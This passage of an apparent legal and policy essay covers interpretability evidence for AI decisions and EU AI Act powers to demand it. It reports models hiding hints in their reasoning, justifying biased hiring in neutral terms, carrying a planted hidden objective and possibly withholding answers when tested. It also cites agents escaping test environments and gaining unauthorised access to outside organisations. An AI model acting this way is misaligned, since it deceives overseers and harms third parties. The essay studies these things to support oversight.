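Their experiments used conventional models that predict things like income and credit risk from tables of data. Of four tools applied to the same prediction about the same person, one attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of twelve features, while another attributed the largest share to the ninth. On a well-known German credit dataset with twenty features, a typical complex model allowed more than a hundred different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. Many tools also use unrealistic combinations of data in their calculations, so a bank could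 alter the explanations by changing how its model treats those combinations, without changing its decisions about real applicants.

This work predates the final AI Act and was done before lenders had much reason to consider language models. With a language model, the firm would, if anything, have more choices to make. It would have to decide whether to assign shares to words, sentences or whole documents, and whether to delete a passage or replace it with neutral text.

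Bordt and colleagues wrote that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision. This is persuasive as a claim about dividing responsibility into shares, but some narrower statements are true or false. Anyone with access to the same model could check whether removing the missed payment raises approvals from 30 to 71. The bank's freedom is mostly in choosing which facts to report. A court can limit that freedom by fixing the method in advance, as the Bayreuth court did when it ordered a credit agency to recalculate its scores without each item. Bordt and colleagues preferred testing a system's decisions to testing its explanations. For discrimination this seems right, because the surname test exposes a problem that the bank's explanation can leave out.

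### Reasons that models write themselves

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and companies have trained reasoning models to produce long ones. A chain of thought would be a convenient explanation if it were faithful to the model's actual reasoning. Nobody has a complete record of that reasoning to compare it with, so researchers test this by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the model mentions it.

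In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chen and colleagues also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

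Young then tested twelve openly released reasoning models on 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and again with each type of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced when it switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The acknowledgment rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

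Young also used a looser method that accepted certain keywords as an acknowledgment and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods often disagreed:

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
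| Hidden tags contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the clearest example, models nearly always mentioned the professor but, according to Claude, admitted relying on the professor's opinion only about half the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also distinguishes acknowledging a factor from accurately reporting its influence. A rule requiring faithful reasons would have to choose between these standards. Even a single model's score depends heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, a difference Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a more generous judge.

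A customer often sees only the final answer. Keyword searches found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and never in its answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information, but the data don't support so strong a claim, since an answer to a multiple-choice question may just be too short to mention everything. The two-sentence justification an applicant receives is still likely to contain less of the truth than the chain of thought before it, which only the software firm can see, if anyone can.

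These tests catch only the omission of a factor that the researchers planted. A model could pass by mentioning the hint and still misdescribe everything else. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that even unfaithful chains of thought may help people detect dangerous behaviour, as long as what a model writes is related to what it does. An overseer who wants to catch most problems can accept some unfaithfulness, but someone contesting a single refusal needs the reasons in her own case to be right.

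### Plausible reasons for any decision

Language models are good at justifying decisions they did not make. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models scenarios that already stated the outcome, such as a rejected credit application, and asked them only to explain it. Veldanda also had the same models justify the opposite outcome in the same scenario. So a fluent and relevant justification is weak evidence about what caused a decision.

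Veldanda mainly wanted to know whether the justifications changed with the person's name or another personal characteristic. The two justifications in each pair differed in length by 30 words on average, though the median difference was only 13.5. Veldanda reports overwhelming statistical significance, but the test used only the size of each difference, not its direction. Sizes are never negative, so almost any variation in wording would have produced a significant result, including variation between two names from the same group. The experiment shows that explanations are sensitive to small changes in a file, but it is much weaker evidence that they are systematically worse for some groups.

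*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides stronger evidence that a model's stated reasons can hide a bias. The researchers asked commercial and openly released models to decide which job candidates to interview, and instructed them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in a simple version of the test. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning justified the decisions in neutral-sounding terms and did not reveal the bias.

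Comparing pairs of candidates revealed the problem, so behavioural evidence was enough to find it once the test was realistic. The written explanations, the part a rejected candidate might receive, did not help reveal it.

### Probes and edited activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. Suppose, unrealistically, that a layer of the lender's model produces only two numbers for each file. Files average (3, 1) when the surname is from one group and (1, 1) when it is from another. The averages differ only in the first number, so a probe could sort new files by whether that number is above or below 2. If it sorts them correctly, the activations contain information about the surname group.

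Later layers of the model might still not use the information in the first number. To find out, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Karvonen and Marks calculated the average difference between groups in this way and then moved every candidate's activations to the midpoint. The equivalent in the two-number example would be to set the first number to 2 for every file and leave the second unchanged. If changing the surname then no longer affected the approval rate, the surname had very probably been affecting approvals through the first number.

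In the hiring experiment, this edit cut the bias to below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. The researchers had calculated the differences from short artificial scenarios, but the edit also worked on real CVs. It still worked when they removed the names and signalled race only through membership of a college's alumni network. This suggests the models had inferred race from the college, though colleges also differ in prestige and location. The edit reduced the models' scores on a general knowledge test by under 0.5% for two models and by between 1% and 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.

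Karvonen and Marks removed a difference that was already present in the model, and an existing bias disappeared. This supported the legally important claim that information related to race was affecting decisions, though only across the whole set of candidates and not for any particular person. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment is weaker evidence of influence, because they had to add forty times the natural difference to overturn most approvals.

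Probes can also test whether a chain of thought is real reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes work from 2026 in which researchers probed activations and found what they called "Reasoning Theater", where a model settles on an answer early but keeps writing out reasoning as if it were still deciding.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder tries to list whatever is there. It approximates a model's activations as a sum of features:

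activations ≈ constant + strength₁ × feature₁ + strength₂ × feature₂ + …

Each feature is a fixed pattern of activations, and training builds a dictionary of many thousands of them. Training penalises the autoencoder for reproducing the activations badly and for using many features at once, so most features have zero strength on any given input. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is strongest and name it, for example "missed payments".

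A feature's name can mislead. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the color of grass. Two of the active features looked almost identical, since both responded to the word "green" and made green-related words more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The ineffective feature turned out to concern the numeric codes web designers use for colors. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

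The researchers then tried ten groups of three to five similar features. Only one feature in each group affected the answer, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 would mean it always put the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when given only the passages that activate each feature most strongly. It scored 0.355 when also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it feeds into. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample, but they are a good reason to be suspicious of any report that a feature explains a decision because it was active.

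### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers use attribution graphs to try to trace how features produce a particular output. They replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute made of features. For a given input, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and discard the weak connections. The remaining connections form a diagram that leads from the words of the input to the output. Researchers can then suppress a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

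Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to add 36 and 59, the model followed two paths at once. One estimated the total, while the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit must be 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

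This is probably because the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts people wrote, but developed its own way of doing arithmetic during training. The school method is correct and gives 95, so checking the explanation for mistakes would not have revealed the mismatch. A model that assesses loans has been trained on many texts about why banks refuse people, and may likewise produce a sensible explanation that is unrelated to its own calculation. The CJEU requires a description of the procedure "actually applied", which such an explanation would hardly provide. Anthropic says one aim of its interpretability research is to find cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what it is doing.

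Attribution graphs are unlikely to explain every refused loan. The researchers wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried. The graph also describes the substitute, which only approximates the model. Adding two numbers takes one short step, but a loan assessment may involve pages of documents and a long chain of thought. Orgad and colleagues similarly object that many studies in the field explain only a model's next word, while real use involves long answers.

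### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret goal and tested whether auditors who did not know about the goal could find it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. The secret goal was to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly, even where users would not want it. For example, the model had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong.

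Four teams who did not know the goal then tried to find it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. They used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find the goal.

This is some of the best evidence that outside experts learn more with deeper access. But the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show how much interpretability contributed. A single team's failure is also weak evidence that black-box access cannot work. And the teams knew there was something to find, which a regulator examining a commercial model would not know.

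Later work partly separates the two advantages. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have preserved much of the information. AI agents with this tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents with other tools did, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

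The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, so they could appeal to a regulator. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the training directly rewards faithfulness. The two models could in principle learn a shared but misleading way to encode the activations. A plausible description of a model's activations therefore needs independent confirmation, just as a plausible explanation of a loan decision does.

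### When simpler methods work better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported some of the most influential negative results. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, especially requests unlike the training data. The team therefore made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. By December 2025, when it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it had given up its more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and turned to practical problems where it could measure progress.

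Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, draws a similar lesson from Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised that it was being tested, in which adding a simple pattern to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

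These results count more against elaborate methods than against looking inside models at all. A probe also uses activations, as does the edit that worked in the hiring experiment, where written instructions against discrimination had failed. For a known concern such as race, a simple method may be the best choice, and is easier to explain to a court. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful when nobody knows what to look for, which was the problem the auditing teams faced.

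### Use before release and in investigations

Developers now use some of these methods on models they are about to release. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to find cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. They checked these findings with other methods.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, may be getting less informative. In its system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as much better than earlier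 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Another reason is that Anthropic has had real incidents to investigate, including one in which a Claude model attacked a software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A refused applicant has the same question about the decision on their application.

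If models keep doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, explanations based on their written reasons will become less faithful, and interpretability evidence will become more valuable, though no more reliable. Developers' own use of interpretability methods is encouraging, but they can follow up an uncertain finding with more experiments, while a refused applicant or a regulator has to decide whether to rely on it.

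### Presence, influence and absence

The easiest claim to support is that a model's activations contain certain information. A probe that works on new data is good evidence of this if a comparable probe trained on shuffled labels fails. Otherwise, the probe itself may have learned the pattern. In the loan example, a software firm with the model's weights could probably show that the activations reflect the applicant's surname. That would be unsurprising, because the model has to read the surname to process the form, and it would be almost no evidence of why the bank refused her.

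A claim that the information influenced an output requires evidence from an intervention. The evidence is strongest when the intervention makes a change of a size that occurs naturally, when similar changes to unrelated information have much less effect, and when the result agrees with a behavioural test. Current methods can meet this standard for some simple properties across many cases, as the hiring experiment did. They are less dependable for a single decision, partly because the model might have answered differently on another run. An expert could tell a court that surname information raised the probability of refusal for a particular file, but would usually be overstating the evidence by claiming that the surname caused the refusal.

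No existing method can establish that a trait is absent. Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders and found no feature for race, even though a simple average of activations showed that Gemma distinguished between the two groups of names. A search may find nothing because the feature is absent or because the tool missed it. Behavioural tests have a similar limit, although their uncertainty is easier to calculate. If a model never misbehaves in 300 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour under those conditions is probably below 1%. This result is weak evidence about other conditions, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

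A developer can make a more modest claim by measuring how often its methods find deliberately planted problems. If auditors found 18 of 20 planted objectives and then found no hidden objectives in the released model, that would be evidence that the model has none, though a problem that arose naturally in training might be harder to find than a planted one.

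## What the EU AI Act lets regulators obtain from developers

The AI Act places duties directly on the companies that train general-purpose models, so a regulator can reach them without starting from an individual decision such as a refused loan. These companies must document their models, except for some open-source developers, and the few that train the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand information and examine a model, including its weights and activations. But no provision explicitly requires developers to produce interpretability evidence.

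### Records for every model

Article 53(1)(a) requires developers to keep technical records that include evaluation results, but Annex XI, which sets the minimum contents of those records, does not list interpretability. Annex XI also requires each item only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

A developer that used interpretability methods in its tests would probably have to document the results. Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, would presumably count as an evaluation.

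Developers do not have to provide these records for a model released under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model poses systemic risk. This exception does little harm to interpretability, since anyone can download the weights and study them, but outsiders cannot tell from the weights how the developer tested the model.

Article 53(6), in the text published by the European Commission, lets the Commission amend Annex XI as technology develops. The Commission could add an item such as "results of tests on the model's internal computations" without a new statute, although the European Parliament or the Council could block the change. It would be harder to force developers to run such tests this way, because Annex XI only lists what a document must contain. A developer that had run no tests could write "none" beside the new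 item, though the AI Office would then know to question that developer.

### Risk duties for the most advanced models

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. This means a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market or cause widespread harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (roughly, each weight) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A developer that trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about

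6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

and is just over the threshold.

Tripathy and Buckmann found a hidden racial bias in Gemma-3-12B. The model has 12 billion parameters and Google trained it on about 12 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at less than a tenth of the threshold. The European Commission can designate further models because of their capabilities, number of users or access to tools, but it would be unlikely to choose one this small. Article 55 therefore does not apply to Gemma-3-12B, even though its bias is one of the clearest examples of a problem that researchers found only by looking inside a model.

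The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these extra duties, according to a statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Each company must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect its model against theft. It must also evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (*Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Such testing normally produces behavioural evidence. The phrase "protocols and tools" is broad enough to include interpretability methods, but it does not name them.

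### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. The European Commission (2025) says that developers can rely on the code's safety chapter to comply with their duties for models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out four steps that a developer has to complete before releasing a model. The developer identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and mitigates any that are not.

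Interpretability matters at the first step because Appendix 1.3.3 lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk. A developer might write that nobody fully understands how its model works and that this makes hidden faults harder to rule out. That would meet the Code's requirement to consider this source of risk without making the model any easier to explain.

The second step includes model evaluations. The chapter's examples of suitable methods include question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing and simulations, which mainly study what a model does. However, Appendix 3.4 requires the developer to give evaluators adequate access, including, as appropriate, "access to model activations, gradients, logits". This is most of what Casper and colleagues call white-box access, and it is the closest the Code comes to requiring interpretability evidence.

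Appendix 3.4 has two weaknesses. The developer makes the first judgement about what is appropriate, and evaluators who receive activations do not have to use them and could test the model only with prompts. The provision would help most when independent outside evaluators want to study the model's internals and the developer would rather they did not. The AI Office could then ask the developer why it considered access to activations inappropriate.

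Under Commitment 7, the developer must send the AI Office a report on how it assessed and mitigated the risks. It must also provide an unredacted copy of its general safety framework within five business days of confirming the framework. The AI Office therefore receives much of this information without requesting it. If a developer concludes that its model does not deceive evaluators, the AI Office can see what kind of evidence supports that conclusion.

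Samwald and colleagues also warn that information about a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer learns of it, so developers need ways to record the information beforehand. Activations disappear especially quickly, but keeping them all would be impractical. A model with 100 layers that produces 10,000 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, would generate 2 megabytes per token, or 20 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Developers could more realistically keep the exact inputs, the model version and the random choices, so that someone could rerun the conversation and record the activations then.

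### A standard that rises with the research

The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods is the most promising way to make interpretability compulsory under the current rules. As interpretability improves, that standard could come to include it without any amendment to the Act or the Code.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which covers elicitation, the techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the chance that the model deceives its evaluators. Appendix 3.3 sets the same standard for testing whether safeguards work.

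Suppose a developer asks its model 1,000 questions about building a biological weapon, and the model gets nearly all of them wrong. The model may be unable to answer them, or it may have detected the test and withheld correct answers. More questions of the same kind would not settle which explanation is right, but researchers could look for a pattern in the model's activations that represents being tested, suppress it and repeat the questions. If the score rises sharply, the model was withholding correct answers. If the score stays low, the model probably can't answer the questions, though the researchers might have suppressed the wrong pattern.

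Anthropic already uses similar methods to study whether its models recognise tests. If several developers could do this reliably, a developer that did not check would struggle to show that its evaluations were state of the art.

This argument has several good replies. The techniques in Appendix 3.2 include giving the model more computing time, better tools and further training. Further training often draws out a hidden ability, and it requires access to the weights but no interpretation of the activations. Samwald and colleagues accept alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, as well as less advanced methods that can conclusively rule out the risk. Article 55 refers to "standardised" protocols, and no standard interpretability test exists for language models.

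Experts would also have to agree on which methods are state of the art. Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they performed worse than simple probes, so a regulator that had required them in 2024 would have chosen badly. However, Article 55 omits the words "generally acknowledged", which Article 25(4) uses for the help that suppliers owe to firms further down the chain. A method could therefore qualify under Article 55 before most experts accept it.

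The standard could plausibly make interpretability compulsory for a narrow purpose, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Behavioural tests are weakest for this purpose, and simple interpretability methods already give useful results. Developers would also have to revisit the question, because the Code requires them to keep their safety frameworks state of the art and reassess them at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. The standard is much less likely to require a general explanation of how a model works, because no method can provide one.

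### Developers that did not sign

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the Commission's list of signatories as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

A developer that does not sign the Code still has all the duties in the Act. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which it can choose itself. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such developers compare their own measures with the Code's, and warned that they might receive more requests for information and access. A non-signer could therefore refuse to give outside evaluators activations under Appendix 3.4, but it would need another convincing way to show that its evaluations were good enough. Even for developers that sign, the Code states that following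 it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Requests for information

The Commission prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" and says it may use its formal powers when they are not sufficient. Those powers correspond roughly to the three demands a legislature could make of a developer:

| Demand | Main provision | Who does the interpretability work |
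|---|---|---|
| Hand over evidence | Article 91 | The developer, if it has already done any |
| Let someone examine the model | Article 92 | The Commission or its experts |
| Create new evidence | Articles 55 and 93, indirectly | The developer |

When the Commission requests documents or "any additional information" under Article 91, it must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline. The scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to make a request.

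The Commission can clearly request interpretability evidence that already exists, if it bears on compliance. For example, if a developer's researchers found signs that a model recognised safety tests, the Commission could ask for their internal report even if the developer had left it out of the official documentation. A developer that falsely denied having the report would risk a fine for misleading the Commission.

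It is less clear whether the Commission can use Article 91 to make a developer produce something new. "Additional information" has to go beyond the existing documents, so the developer may well have to write a new answer, such as an explanation of why it ran no tests on activations. But the developer would already know that reason. If the Commission asked it to train a probe on 10,000 prompts and report the accuracy, nobody would know the answer until someone ran the experiment.

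Competition law offers a rough comparison. In *Orkem* (1989), a case about the Commission's investigative powers, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could compel a company to provide information about facts known to it and documents in its possession. The AI Act has its own wording, which the Court has not interpreted on this point, but the Act's structure supports a similar limit. According to the European Commission's text of Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The Commission would have much less need for that power if Article 91 already let it order any experiment.

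### Access to the model

The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model under Article 92. A formal alert from the scientific panel can prompt an evaluation. The article mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which software usually uses to send requests to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

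The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the details and entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for the weights and for access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". On a plain reading, this covers recording and changing activations, as Karvonen and Marks did in their hiring experiment. Under Article 2, the Commission can also demand as much access as the developer's employees have.

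Employee-level access could be valuable because some developers have built their own interpretability tools. Anthropic's staff can use a tool that describes activations in words, and an outside expert might need months to build an equivalent for a new model. The regulation does not specify whether access to a model includes the software employees use to study it. The Commission could reasonably argue that it does, since Article 92 refers to "tools" and the developer may not impose constraints that materially impede an evaluation.

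The regulation is less helpful for obtaining training data, which it does not list. The teams that found a planted objective in Anthropic's auditing experiment had the training data as well as the weights. The Commission could argue that employees have access to the data, but a developer could reply that the data is not an element of the model. The Commission could also request information about the data under Article 91.

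The Commission has to specify in advance what access it wants, and it can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. These minimums matter because interpretability experiments often run the same input thousands of times with small changes. A developer that allowed only a few requests a minute could make such an experiment impossible without refusing access.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise, the developer could see which prompts and features interested the evaluators and train the model to pass the same tests later. But without the developer's logs, there may be no independent record if the two sides later disagree about what happened, so the evaluators would need to keep their own careful records.

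### Finding people to do the work

Access is useful only if the Commission has staff who know how to use it. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 people at the AI Office work on AI safety. Besides using this access, they have many other tasks, such as reading developers' reports.

The Commission can appoint outside experts through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares ownership, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with one during at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, but the developer can object that an expert is not independent. Applying these criteria strictly would be difficult in interpretability, because many leading researchers work for developers or have recently collaborated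 with them.

Suppose the AI Office wanted to know whether a model recognises safety tests. Its experts could run the model on test questions and on similar requests from ordinary users, record the activations and train a probe to tell the two apart. They could then suppress the pattern the probe had found and see whether the model behaved worse. As controls, they would suppress unrelated patterns and try the probe on new examples. The developer would provide access but would not have to do the analysis.

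This is the strongest legal route to interpretability evidence in the AI Act, and it applies even if the developer has done no research of its own. The Commission would still have to show that the access it wanted was appropriate to the aim of the evaluation. That should be fairly easy if the aim is to find out whether a model detects that it is being tested. It would be harder to justify a request for all the weights just to check whether a developer had filled in its documentation correctly.

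### Making a developer run the tests

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order risk reduction when an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Using an interpretability tool is arguably sometimes a way to reduce risk. For example, if evaluators found that a model occasionally deceived its users, the Commission might require the developer to monitor activations for signs of deception.

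A developer would have good grounds to resist an order that specified which tool to use. It could offer to retrain the model or monitor its outputs instead, and the Commission would have to explain why that was not enough. The Commission's explanation would be more convincing if its own evaluation had already shown that the deception could be detected in the model's activations but not in its outputs.

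The Commission may find it easier to obtain interpretability evidence by agreement than by compulsion. Article 93 allows a developer to offer commitments to address a systemic risk, which the Commission can then make binding. For example, a developer that wanted to avoid restrictions on its model might offer to test the model's activations before each release. If the Commission made that commitment binding, breaking it could lead to a fine.

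The Commission can also put pressure on a developer by rejecting weak evidence. If a developer relies on behavioural tests that its model could easily recognise as tests, the Commission might find that the evaluation did not reflect the state of the art. The developer would then have to produce better evidence, and interpretability might be the quickest way to get it. The Commission can therefore make a developer create an analysis, though it has no clear power to order a particular experiment.

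### Fines and interim measures

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can do this if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives false or incomplete information, fails to carry out a measure under Article 93, or does not provide access for an evaluation. When setting the amount, it must consider any commitments the developer made under the Code.

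Refusing access is therefore itself a breach, so the Commission would not first have to prove that the model was dangerous. A developer that considers a request for its weights unlawful can challenge it in court, but it takes a financial risk if it simply refuses.

The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* quotes AI Office director Lucilla Sioli as saying that the Commission might restrict a model's availability "in extreme cases".

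The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. Developers replace their models much faster than this, and the implementing regulation does not require them to keep old weights. The Commission may therefore need to request access early if it wants to examine the model involved in an incident.

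### The first requests, in 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests in the week of 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August). She said the requests went to some developers of the most advanced models, without naming them. The Commission asked how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored the use of released models. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

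On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office sent both companies requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

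It is unclear when OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives October, apparently following a Bloomberg report. But *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen was still describing the "first requests" in October, and the topics were nearly the same as in August. The August date for the first round is well supported because it comes from an interview with Virkkunen the same week. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been part of that round, received more specific questions in October, or both.

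None of these accounts mentions a request for weights, activations or interpretability results. The closest they come is mentioning outside evaluators' access, which under the Code can include activations. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so it had apparently not yet used its power to examine a model.

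On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on incidents in which developers lost control of models and on the "monitorability of models", or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Interpretability evidence could be useful in such incidents because logs can show which commands an agent ran when it left the test environment, but may not show whether it understood that the target was real.

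Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or slip to January. The Commission can use its investigative powers to ask to examine a model before proceedings begin. Opening proceedings would bring it closer to imposing a fine.

### The research exemption

Both companies could argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents, because they happened during tests. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before their release, and Article 2(8) excludes such activities from the scope of the Act.

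Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He considered it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could enforce it if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

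The exemption depends on whether the developer has released the model. The location of the damage does not obviously change that, although the comparison is appealing because the organisations that the agents hacked were not part of anyone's experiment. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks out of a closed test does not fit that definition well, so the exclusion may not help the Commission.

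The Commission would have a better case if it focused on a model that the developer later released. Article 55 requires the developer to assess that model's risks, and an escape during testing is important evidence of them. If the developer ignored the escape, its assessment of the released model was inadequate, whether or not the Act covered the escape itself. Bloomberg's sources described a slightly broader theory, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies also signed the Code, in which signatories recognise that they should manage risks during development, before a model reaches the market. A voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act, but having signed it, the companies would find it awkward to argue that their conduct before release is irrelevant.

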